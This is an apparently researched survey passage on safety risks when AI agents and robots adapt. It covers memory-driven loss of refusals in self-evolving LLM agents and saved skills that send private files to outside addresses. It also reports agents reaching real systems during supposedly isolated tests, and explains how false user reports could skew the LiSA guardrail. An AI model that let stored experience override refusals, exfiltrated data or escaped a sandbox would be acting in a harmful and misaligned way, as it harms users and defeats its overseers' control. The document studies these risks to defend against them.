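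Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules lowered the 71.8% rate to 51.4% and raised SE-Agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Even with these improvements, the agents were much less safe than they were without memory.

### Evidence from newer models

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar decline in seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. It used different memory systems and tests from the 2025 study, so it is not an exact replication. The agents stored experience from harmless tasks only, then faced risky or harmful tasks in web and household settings. With one memory system, the rate of unsafe behaviour rose in all 21 combinations of model and test. In a web-browsing test, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude and from 48% to 61% for DeepSeek.

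Longer prompts can also affect a model, so the team replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. With the second memory system, DeepSeek's rate in the web-browsing test was 64% with memories and 49% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories seems to explain most of the rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to memories of completed tasks, which record how to act but contain little about when to decline. When the team added refusals to the memory, unsafe behaviour rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks.

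*MemEvoBench* (2026) also supports the claim that memory matters, because unsafe behaviour dropped substantially when the altered memories were removed. Selecting which memories to keep can make the problem worse. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a memory that keeps only what improves task performance will gradually lose its safety warnings.

A saved procedure can also cause harm in a task nobody intended to be harmful. For example, a user might ask a coding agent to install a script that sends private settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard setup. If someone later asks for the standard setup, the agent leaks their files. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Practice Makes Unsafe* with four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, all running on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Each agent worked through nine malicious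 and nine harmless tasks, then did three harmless ones in a new session with only its saved skills.

All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When harmless tasks replaced the malicious ones, the average rate of harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This drop is compatible with the findings of Zhao and colleagues, who tested agents on risky or harmful tasks, because ordinary experience can make an agent more willing to obey a harmful request without making its ordinary work harmful.

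Mao and colleagues' remedy, SafeEvolve, checks each skill when the agent saves it and again when the agent retrieves it. In tests on one of the agents, SafeEvolve cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also cut the share of tasks completed from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a variant that tries to keep a skill's useful steps, harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of tasks, which seems a better tradeoff unless the harm is severe.

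### Trials with digital side effects

For a language-model agent, a trial is any action that changes something outside its own workspace, such as sending an email, deleting a file or making a purchase. Some trials are easier to reverse than others. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but cannot take back an email that a customer has read. The table lists some ways to limit the harm.

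| Action | Dry run | Way back | Limit on permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Save it as a draft | Hold it for ten minutes before it leaves | The agent can write drafts but not send them |
| Delete files | List the files that would go | Move them to a recycling folder for 30 days | The agent cannot delete anything permanently |
| Buy a part | Fill the basket and show the total | Cancel before the seller ships it | The payment system enforces a spending cap |

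A dry run shows what an action would do without carrying it out. If the company's agent wants to delete old delivery records, for example, a list of the files it would delete might show that its rule also covers this month's invoices. A dry run has its own reality gap, because the list is accurate only if nobody adds a file before the deletion, and a draft email does not show how the customer will react.

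Developers can also let the agent try a new tool on a copy of the data with no network connection. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents had reached real systems during tests the developers had believed were isolated. Developers therefore need to test the isolation before the agent uses the copy.

Permissions can let an agent prepare actions without letting it carry them out. The agent holds the credentials to write drafts, list files and fill shopping baskets, while a separate program holds those to send, delete and pay. An agent's memories can weaken its refusals and the effect of instructions in its prompt, but they cannot let it spend money through an account it has no access to.

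Limits also have to cover totals, because a cap of £20 per refund still allows 500 refunds, or £10,000, in a day. A payment system can enforce a daily limit on the total refunded, which is stricter than SCARED's limit on average cost.

Saving a lesson changes how the agent handles later tasks. It therefore makes sense to hold new notes and tools in a trial area until they pass a check, and to keep old versions of the memory so that an operator can restore them.

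### LiSA: adapting the safeguards themselves

A *guardrail* is a model or program that allows or refuses an agent's proposed actions. A general-purpose guardrail may not know local rules, such as which staff may see a customer's phone number. Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*, adapt a guardrail to its workplace using occasional reports from users. The guardrail's weights stay fixed, and LiSA changes only the written rules in its prompt:

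1. During the day, the guardrail allows or refuses actions, and users report mistakes.
2. At the end of the day, a language model turns the new reports into broad rules.
3. Where similar cases have different right answers, LiSA also writes narrow rules about what separates them.
4. For each later action, LiSA retrieves the most relevant rules, but it uses a broad rule only if enough evidence supports it. If no rule qualifies, the guardrail decides as it did originally.

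To judge the evidence, LiSA counts the cases that support a broad rule, s, and those that contradict it, c. It starts by treating every possible accuracy of the rule as equally likely. After the counts, its belief about the accuracy is a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. LiSA takes the 5th percentile of this distribution as a cautious estimate and uses the rule only if the estimate is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the estimate is

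0.05^(1/(s + 1)),

which is 0.22 after one supporting case, just under 0.55 after four and 0.61 after five. A new rule therefore needs five supporting cases, or about seven if one case contradicts it. The idea is the same as SafeAPT's lower confidence bound: a rule that has been right once out of once has a perfect record but little evidence behind it.

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two sets of privacy decisions and one set of harmful requests to agents, over five or ten simulated days. They measured performance with the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect guardrail. With the small model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail, LiSA raised the average score from 0.818 to 0.962, compared with 0.936 for the best competing memory method.

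The evidence check helped most when reports were unreliable. With 20% of the reported labels reversed, LiSA scored 0.917 with the check and 0.854 without it. With accurate reports, removing the check hardly changed the average, while removing the narrow rules lowered it to 0.931.

In the simulation, LiSA received a report of every mistake at the end of each day. Real users report only some mistakes, and they are probably more likely to notice a refusal that blocks their work than a leak of someone else's data, so their reports could make the guardrail steadily more permissive. The reversed labels were also independent, whereas colleagues who misunderstand a policy may all make the same wrong report. Five such reports could be enough to establish a false rule.

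Another weakness is how LiSA counts evidence. It pools each day's new reports and credits every broad rule it draws from them with all the reports that have the same label. A new rule in favour of refusing therefore passes the check at once if a day brings five reports that the guardrail should have refused something, even if the reports are about unrelated matters.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that LiSA has no guarantee for the whole system. Their formal result covers individual broad rules, and at the default settings it only limits a rule's expected error to 50%. LiSA does not apply its evidence check to narrow rules. The tests were only in English. Operators can require more evidence for rules that allow actions than for rules that refuse them, which would suit a company that fears leaks more than delays. However, the experiments did not establish how well this controls the balance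 between wrongly allowing and wrongly refusing actions.

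## Asking for help or stopping

Suppose the delivery robot reaches an icy ramp and every gait it knows fails the safety check. It can risk one anyway, ask somebody what to do, or stop. Asking lets the robot learn whether an action is safe without trying it. But people can answer only so many questions, so the robot has to decide when to ask.

### Payoffs as chances of survival

In their 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues model this problem as a series of T rounds. In each round, the agent observes its situation x and either chooses an action y or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent's chance of surviving all T rounds is the product

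μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T).

Multiplying payoffs is a suitable way to model irreversible harm because one payoff of zero makes the product zero, however high the others are. The agent never observes the payoffs. For example, a robot that crosses a ramp safely can observe that it did not fall, but not whether its chance of falling was 1% or 40%. The agent therefore learns only from the mentor's answers.

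Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 99.99% chance of surviving each of 1,000 rounds and the agent has a 99.95% chance, their chances of surviving all 1,000 are about 90% and 61%, so the regret is about 0.3. The aim is for both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Low regret means only that the agent is nearly as safe as its mentor, so a robot with low regret can still fall often if its mentor does.

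The agent also needs a way to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that the mentor's answer in one situation x′ is nearly as safe as the right answer in a similar situation x:

|μ(x, mentor's action in x) − μ(x, mentor's action in x′)| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

For example, suppose L is 0.01 per degree of slope and the mentor chose short steps on a 5-degree ramp. On a 7-degree ramp, short steps are then at most 2 percentage points less safe than whatever the mentor would do there.

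### Why occasional questions can fail

An agent sometimes has to ask for help or gamble, as in the "Heaven or Hell" problem. If one of two footbridges will collapse and a robot can't tell which from what it has learned, it has a 50% chance of survival if it crosses one without asking.

Local generalization rules out such sudden dangers close to a situation the mentor has already answered, but Plaut and colleagues prove that a few well-placed questions are not enough in general. If the share of situations in which an agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means that in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that its mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of situations in advance.

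The proof places all situations on a line from 0 to 1 and divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the most danger in the middle. Both actions are safe at the boundaries, so an answer about one section gives no information about the next.

With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action has, on average, a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored, and in those it guesses wrong about half the time. It therefore makes about 450,000 mistakes, and the chance that none of them causes a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

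The agent could solve this case by asking one question per section, or in 1% of rounds. But as T grows, the number of sections in the proof grows faster than the number of questions, so the agent always has too few. The number of sections must still grow more slowly than T, because if there were as many sections as rounds, each mistake would be so mild that even an agent that was always wrong would survive at least 61% of the time.

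### When an agent can learn the mentor's policy

The proof assumes that the mentor's choice in each section is unrelated to the choices in the others. Real mentors may follow simpler rules. For example, if the robot knows that its mentor switches from normal walking to short steps above some fixed slope, it only has to learn that slope.

*VC dimension* measures this kind of simplicity. It is the largest number of situations for which the set of possible policies includes a policy for every combination of answers. The slope rule has a VC dimension of 1, because no rule of that form gives short steps at 3 degrees and normal walking at 8. In the proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

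The positive result requires more than a finite VC dimension. An adversary who controlled the slopes could keep choosing one between the steepest slope known to call for normal walking and the gentlest known to call for short steps, forcing the robot to guess each time. The result therefore also requires either enough randomness in the situations that no narrow range is too likely, or a set of policies with finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that limits how many mistakes even an adversary can force.

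Under either condition, the following algorithm works:

1. List policies that closely approximate every policy the mentor might have, and give them equal weight.
2. In each round, ask the mentor with a small fixed probability. After such a question, lower the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. If there was no random question, draw a policy at random according to the weights and see which action it proposes.
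4. Find the most similar stored situation in which the mentor chose that same action. If it is too far from the present one, ask the mentor and store the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

When the robot decides whether to ask, it counts only the mentor's earlier answers in favour of the proposed action. Suppose the mentor has chosen normal walking on a 4-degree ramp and short steps on an 8-degree ramp, and the robot's threshold is 2 degrees. On a 7-degree ramp, the drawn policy proposes normal walking. The robot asks, because the nearest ramp where the mentor chose normal walking differs by 3 degrees. The 8-degree ramp differs by only 1 degree, but there the mentor chose short steps.

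The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits what each mistake can cost. If n numbers describe each situation, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

mistakes ≈ T^(1/(2n+1)) and cost per mistake ≈ T^(−2/(2n+1)), so regret ≈ T^(−1/(2n+1)).

As the number of rounds grows, the regret from each mistake shrinks faster than the number of mistakes grows, so total regret falls. With n = 1, these formulas give 10 mistakes over 1,000 rounds, each adding 1 percentage point of regret, for a total of 10 points. Over a million rounds, they give 100 mistakes, each adding 0.01 points, for a total of 1 point.

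This happens because the algorithm takes T as an input and uses a stricter similarity threshold for a longer run. A stricter threshold requires more questions in total, but the stored answers gradually cover the situations the robot meets. In the same example, the share of rounds with a question falls from about 32% to 10%.

### Actions with lasting effects

The 2024 model deals only with survival, so a robot that stayed in its depot forever would have no regret. It also compares the agent and the mentor in the same situations, although the mentor's earlier actions might have led to better situations. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to Markov decision processes in which some moves are irreversible and nobody resets the agent. Regret is now the total reward from the mentor's run minus the total from the agent's run, with both starting from the same state. An agent that makes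 an irreversible mistake at the first step therefore adds to its regret at every later step, even if it does the best it can from there.

The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a guarantee for one problem into a guarantee for a harder one:

1. Take a standard learner that sees the mentor's answer in every round, and show it only a random sample of rounds. If it sees one round in ten, the limit on its total mistakes is ten times the limit for the sampled rounds.
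2. Add the similarity check, so that the agent follows this learner in familiar states and asks elsewhere. The total loss of safety is then at most L × the similarity threshold × the number of mistakes.
3. Show that any algorithm with this kind of safety guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any change to the algorithm.

The last reduction works because the agent imitates a mentor who does the job. Avoiding disaster alone does not usually make an agent good at its job. The agent can earn less than the mentor either by acting worse in the states it reaches or by reaching worse states. The proof defines the survival payoffs in terms of the probabilities of moving between states, so the safety guarantee also limits how far the agent's states drift from the mentor's.

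If the total loss of safety over T steps is R and each step earns at most 1 point, the agent falls behind by at most (T + 1) × R points. For example, with a total loss of 0.001 over 10,000 steps, the agent falls behind by at most about 10 points.

The final theorem allows infinitely many states and a suboptimal mentor, and the agent needs no earlier experience. But it assumes that the agent observes the complete state, knows a learnable set of policies that includes the mentor's, and measures similarity perfectly. It also assumes that local generalization holds for the way actions change the state.

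Both the total regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is only slightly slower than T when n is large. TEMPO's robot policy takes 49 measurements as input. With n = 49 and constants left out, a robot would ask for help on 87% of the steps in a million-step run. The run would have to last 10¹⁰⁰ steps for that share to fall to 10%. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that data recorded before release could greatly reduce the number of questions.

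### Whether agents notice that they need help

A perfect measure of similarity would also be a perfect detector of unfamiliar states, which nobody has built. Wet pavement at 1 °C and ice at −1 °C are close in temperature but require different gaits. A robot that judges similarity by temperature will apply the wrong answer without asking for help.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents decide when to hand control to an expert when conditions differ from those in training. The 19 environments included grid worlds, video games and simulated robot arms. The agents had never worked with an expert before the test, and each step under the expert's control reduced their score.

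None of the 23 methods was best in more than three of the 19 environments. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several of them. Methods that used the agent's confidence in its own actions significantly outperformed a detector of unfamiliar inputs in 10 environments. An asking policy trained directly on the test conditions did much better than the other methods in 10 environments, so better decisions about when to ask were possible. The experts were simulated and always available, and the scores measured reward rather than harm.

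Language-model agents also often fail to ask for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could recover each fact by asking a simulated colleague a specific question. The table gives the results for the database tasks, where a pass means at least one success in three attempts.

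| Model | Passed with all facts given | Passed when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |

No model passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask for missing facts. The GPT models rarely asked, while Gemini asked many poorly targeted questions about the databases. Agents usually have to start work before they can see what is missing. When Claude could read only the task description and not explore the database, the share of missing facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

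These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. It also seems possible to train models to ask for help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions that covered the missing facts, it asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the gains carried over between programming and database tasks.

Experience can make an agent less likely to check. *Experience Rot* (2026) changed the format of a software tool after agents had used it. Agents without experience looked up the new format in every run when it appeared only in the documentation, and in 70% of runs when the meaning of a number had changed. At most 6% of experienced agents did so, although a single search would have found the answer. This is a serious problem for any method that relies on the agent to recognize an unfamiliar situation, because a changed tool can look just like the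 old one.

### Robots that ask questions or hand over control

Zhou and colleagues note that robots still depend largely on people to recover from unfamiliar failures. A person can help by answering a question or by taking the controls, but taking the controls is more work. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) built a robot arm that chooses between these two kinds of help.

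The robot generates ten possible plans and uses a world model to predict their outcomes. A vision-language model then describes the outcomes in words and gives each distinct one a probability of being what the user wants. It also gives a probability to "none of the above". The robot keeps every option above a threshold and acts as follows:

- If only one plan remains, it carries out that plan.
- If several options remain, it asks the user which one they meant.
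- If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control, and later learns from the correction.

For example, suppose the user says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole" and the threshold is 0.2. If the left hole gets a probability of 0.5, the right hole 0.4 and "none" 0.1, both holes remain as options, so the robot asks for help.

Yuan and colleagues labelled the correct options in 80 calibration runs, then set the threshold so that all the correct options remain at least 85% of the time. The table shows the average share of steps that needed human help, counting each question as one step.

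| Task | Yuan and colleagues' method | A person watches and decides when to step in | The robot asks when several policies disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a cup, real robot | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Inserting a block, real robot | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Placing a nut on a peg, simulated | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Asking questions also raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated version, but that is a difference of only three trials out of 20. The 85% guarantee assumes that deployment resembles the calibration runs and that the descriptions match what would happen. If the world model has never encountered ice, it may predict that an unsafe plan will succeed, and the robot will carry it out without asking. An error rate of up to 15% is also far too high when an error could be fatal.

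*UniIntervene* (2026) measured human help while robots were still learning. It reports 57% fewer human interventions and 8.6% higher average success than an earlier method across five real robot-arm tasks. Such figures are hard to compare across experiments. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that they depend heavily on calibration and on the threshold for asking, and recommends reporting both with the results.

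The mentor can also be another AI model. In *Make π0.5 Learn to Call Astra for Reliable Robot Manipulation* (2026), a robot policy consulted OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 61 of 200 simulated episodes. Astra handed control straight back in 48 of them and acted in the other 13. Successes rose from 191 to 195, which could easily be chance. An AI mentor could probably answer more robots at once than a person could. But the theorems are useful only if the mentor is almost always safe, which this test did not measure.

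### When answers come late

In the 2024 model, the mentor's answer arrives within the same round and waiting carries no risk. A real robot has to compare the danger of waiting with the danger of guessing. If s is the risk per second of standing still, w is the expected wait in seconds, a is the remaining risk after following the answer, and g is the risk of the best guess, waiting is safer when

s × w + a < g.

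Suppose a robot's best guess carries a 2% risk, while getting an answer takes 30 seconds and following that answer carries almost no risk. On a quiet pavement, where standing still might carry a risk of 0.001% per second, waiting adds only 0.03%, so the robot should ask. Halfway across a road, the risk might be 0.1% per second. Waiting would then add about 3%, so the robot should keep moving, although it would have been safer to ask before leaving the kerb.

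The wait can grow suddenly when many robots share the same mentors. Suppose ten operators serve a fleet of 1,000 robots and each answers one question a minute, for a total of 600 an hour. If each robot asks once every five hours, the operators receive only 200 questions an hour. But if a frost makes every robot ask at once, the last one waits 100 minutes. Even on the quiet pavement, waiting that long would carry a risk of about 6%, more than the risk of guessing. The theorems limit how often one agent asks over a long run, but not how many agents ask at once.

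### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the usual solution when a robot has no safe option and no mentor to ask. An automatic fallback can stop the robot without waiting for anyone. But stopping has its own risks, especially in traffic.

Asking for help and stopping can fail together, as they did during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many asked for confirmation at once that requests backed up, and the delays added to congestion in some places.

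During a blackout in San Francisco, Waymo robotaxis stopped where they were or pulled over, and some blocked intersections (Fortune, *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout*, 2025). Waymo suspended its service until the following evening. The blackout also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), which warned that hundreds of stationary taxis could block emergency crews after an earthquake or during a fire.

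Stopped cars also blocked one another. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. Remote helpers who treat each car as a separate case may not be able to do this. Stopping can therefore be unsafe for a fleet even when it is safe for a single car.

Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo also planned an update to let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce requests for help, but each crossing will depend more on the car's own decisions. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should respond to a mishandled blackout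 by requiring some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor can act safely almost all the time in an application, it may be better not to use an agent there at all.

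## Testing whether an adaptation method is safe

Before an operator lets delivery robots adapt on real ice, someone has to measure how much harm adapting causes, because a robot that ends up with an excellent gait may have fallen a dozen times while learning it.

### What a test has to record

Suppose testers compare two adaptation methods on ice with a policy that never changes. Each gets 50 runs of 20 deliveries, with these invented results:

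| | No adaptation | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in deliveries 1 to 5 | 25 | 60 | 10 |
| Falls in deliveries 6 to 20 | 75 | 5 | 10 |
| Deliveries on time at the end of a run | 60% | 95% | 85% |

Over whole runs, method A leads to 65 falls and method B to 20, but testers who looked only at the later deliveries would choose A. If the ice lasts for only five deliveries, A is worse than not adapting at all. Compared with B, A causes one extra fall per run at the start and then prevents one about every 150 deliveries, so it is safer only if the robot makes more than about 150 further deliveries in the same conditions.

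*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its full method had fewer violations early in training, but that the difference shrank later. An average over the whole run would obscure this change, so testers should report violations by phase, along with the number of trials in each.

A safety test should measure final performance as well as violations, because a robot that stands still never falls but also does nothing useful. High performance alone is no evidence of safety. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), learning without constraints earned high reward but caused substantially more violations.

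The unchanged policy has to be tested under the same conditions as the adapting ones. Otherwise, a difference in results may only mean that one policy had easier conditions, such as less slippery ice. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tests image classifiers this way, running three adaptation methods and the original model on the same batches of images. On a robot, the unchanged policy also causes falls, so testers might tether the robot while running it.

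Testers need to record the severity of collisions as well as their number, because a scuffed bumper and a broken wrist each count as one collision. They could log the energy of each impact and report the worst one as well as the total.

### Shifts that the designers did not prepare for

Many methods, including SafeAPT, assume that real conditions lie within the range their designers simulated. For the hockey task, Kaushik and colleagues varied friction between 0.4 and 0.7 in simulation and tuned their statistical models on transfers between simulated conditions. A test within the simulated range shows whether the robot chooses well among suitable options, but not what it does when no option is suitable, which is probably when it is most dangerous.

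Developers also tune their systems to tests they know about. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers developers who have already calibrated a system to pass the test. It therefore makes sense for a separate group to choose some of the shifts and keep them secret until the design is final. For the delivery robot, these might include friction lower than any in the simulator, ice combined with a heavy parcel and a weak motor, or a plastic bag caught around one leg.

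*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes three ways to judge whether testing is complete: a low estimated probability of failure, coverage of the possible disturbances, and coverage of the states the system can reach. A thousand deliveries on dry pavement without a failure would give a low estimated probability of failure but would cover few of the possible disturbances and reachable states.

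It is hard to choose test shifts that are neither too easy nor too difficult to be useful. According to *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), adapting is fairly simple in many standard simulated tasks, but combining changing conditions with safety constraints can make a task prohibitively difficult. Testers can increase the severity of each shift in steps and report the level at which safety violations begin.

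### What a count of zero proves

If each trial has a chance p of a violation and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 120 independent trials produce no violations, the 95% upper confidence bound on the violation rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/120), or about 2.5%. A method with a higher violation rate would produce 120 clean trials less than 5% of the time. The common "rule of three" approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of trials, and also gives 2.5% here. It works because −ln 0.05 is about 3, but it overestimates the bound when n is small.

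| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| About 300,000 | 0.001% |

The last row shows why developers can hardly confirm the earlier limit of 1 in 100,000 per trial by testing alone.

The bound on the failure rate differs from the chance that the next trial fails. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), a paper on software agents whose actions people approve, makes this distinction for a rule of "ten clean approvals". Ten clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of 26%, but if every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the chance that the eleventh trial fails is 1/12, or about 8%.

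SafeAPT's clean record on a real arm came from 8 runs of up to 15 trials each. Trials within a run are not independent because the robot uses the results of earlier trials to choose each new one, so one mistake in its safety model could cause several failures in a row. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give other reasons why failures cluster. A system may stay in conditions that make it fail, or its first failure may corrupt its internal state.

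Testers can avoid this problem by counting runs instead of trials. If none of 8 runs contains a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs that would contain one is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. This bound is valid only if the runs are independent, but the trials within a run can be correlated.

The two bounds give about the same risk per run, since 15 independent trials with a 2.5% risk each have about a 31% chance of including a violation. But they differ for single trials, because if every trial in a bad run has a violation, the violation rate per trial could also be as high as 31%.

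A dangerous method can look safe in testing when its violations cluster. Suppose a method breaks the limit in 10% of trials overall, and 95% of violations are followed by another in the next trial. The method would have about a 23% chance of completing 8 separate runs of 15 trials without a violation. If its violations were independent, the chance would be about three in a million.

Salako and Zhao also find that, in some scenarios, a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. One likely reason is that a few isolated failures are evidence against clustering, which makes the successes between them stronger evidence of reliability.

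Kaushik and colleagues generated a separate repertoire for each of the 8 runs, but every run used the same setup and sliding surface, so the 31% bound applies only to runs in that setup. For a claim about new surfaces, n is the number of surfaces tested. Having no failures on one surface gives an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate, which is almost no information.

Tracking several kinds of harm weakens the bound further. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, start from a simple formula that covers M kinds of event at once:

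ln(M / 0.05) / n.

If testers look for falls, broken parcels, collisions and motor damage and see none of them in 120 independent trials, the upper bound on the probability of each is about 3.7%. The formula requires a complete list of the possible kinds of failure. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of possible kinds is unlimited, no useful bound fixed before seeing the data is always valid.

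### Comparing candidates with fewer real trials

Real trials are slow, so researchers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a robot arm on three tasks, such as setting a cup upright. They varied the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, including values absent from training. Running every feasible combination took 2,331 real evaluations of about a minute each.

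They then used these recorded results to simulate a tester limited to 100 trials per task. The tester runs 30 random conditions and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores for untested conditions. After that, the tester repeatedly picks the condition expected to add the most information to the model. This method typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials. The reduction is useful, but it was measured in a replay where each condition had one fixed result, and the team assumed that the policy's randomness was negligible.

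Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, rank checkpoints, which are copies of a policy saved during training, without running them at all. Their method uses recordings of successful runs:

1. At each step of a recording, compare the action the checkpoint would choose with the recorded one.
2. Give a score of 1 if the difference is no larger than a threshold, which comes from how much recorded actions vary in similar situations. Larger differences score less.
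3. Multiply together all the scores up to each step, then average these running products over the recording.

Multiplying the scores gives early mistakes more weight, since a robot that has already gone wrong may never reach the later situations. Suppose one step of a 100-step recording scores 0.37 and the rest score 1. The final score is 0.49 if the mistake comes at step 20 and 0.87 if it comes at step 80. A plain average would be 0.99 in both cases.

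To check the rankings, the team ran ten checkpoints 30 times each for every combination of three tasks and two policy types, for a total of 1,800 real runs. RACE's rankings matched real success better than the standard measures did. In simulation, the best of 12 checkpoints was among RACE's top five 95% of the time when the recordings were demonstrations like those used in training, so a developer could often skip real trials of the other seven.

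### What rankings miss about rare harm

Both studies measured how well the robot did its task, so a checkpoint that knocks over a glass while placing the apple in the bowl could receive the same success score as one that doesn't. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that RACE cannot establish whether a policy would recover from an error or how it would behave in unfamiliar states. RACE also only ranks checkpoints against each other, so the top-ranked one could still be dangerous.

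Rare harm is hard to detect even in real runs. A policy that causes an accident in 1 run out of 50 has a 55% chance of causing none in 30 runs. Liao and colleagues' method also has this problem, because it runs each condition only once, which will usually miss an accident that happens in 1% of runs under that condition.

Average success can also rise while the hardest cases get worse. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) reports that, as robot policies were trained, later checkpoints often had equal or higher average success but were less likely to succeed even once in many attempts from difficult starting positions. If few deliveries involve icy ramps, ranking policies by average success could favour the one that handles those ramps worst.

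It makes sense to use rankings to choose one candidate, then use the trials this saves to measure its harm. These must be new trials, because a candidate may have had no violations during selection by luck. If ten candidates each break the limit in 5% of trials and each gets 30 independent trials, there is a 91% chance that at least one has no violations. The test conditions should also be a random sample of those expected in use. Conditions chosen because they teach a model the most are not a random sample, so the formula for zero violations does not apply to them directly.

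### A staged release

The table gives one possible procedure for releasing the delivery robot's adaptation method in stages.

| Stage | Conditions | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Prepared and secret shifts | Violations stay within the limit in every shift | A shift breaks the limit: redesign the method |
| Supervised trials | Closed site, trained staff, tethered robots | 59 runs in a row are clean | Any violation: return to simulation |
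| Limited release | 20 robots at walking pace, away from roads | 299 runs in a row are clean | Any injury or new kind of harm: return to supervised trials |
| Wider release | The whole fleet, added in batches | Each batch stays within the limit | Violations exceed the limit: restore the last approved policy and return to limited release |

Testing at one stage can't replace testing at the next. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotics competition that moved from simulation to real robots and then to a final at a new site. The two teams with the highest simulation scores finished fourth and fifth overall. The sixth-place team had by far the lowest simulation score of the top six but the third-highest score at the final site. The competition scored task performance, but safety in simulation could be just as poor a guide to safety in later stages.

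Simulation is still worth doing first. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that developers of self-driving cars need considerable confidence in them before testing on public roads, and that simulation without failures adds to that confidence.

In the supervised stage, an operator who wants 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of adaptation runs contain a violation needs 59 runs without one, since 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. With 20 trials per run and ten minutes per trial, that takes five robots about 40 hours each. Every run has to start from the original policy with an empty memory, so that the runs test the adaptation method and not just one gait it happened to find.

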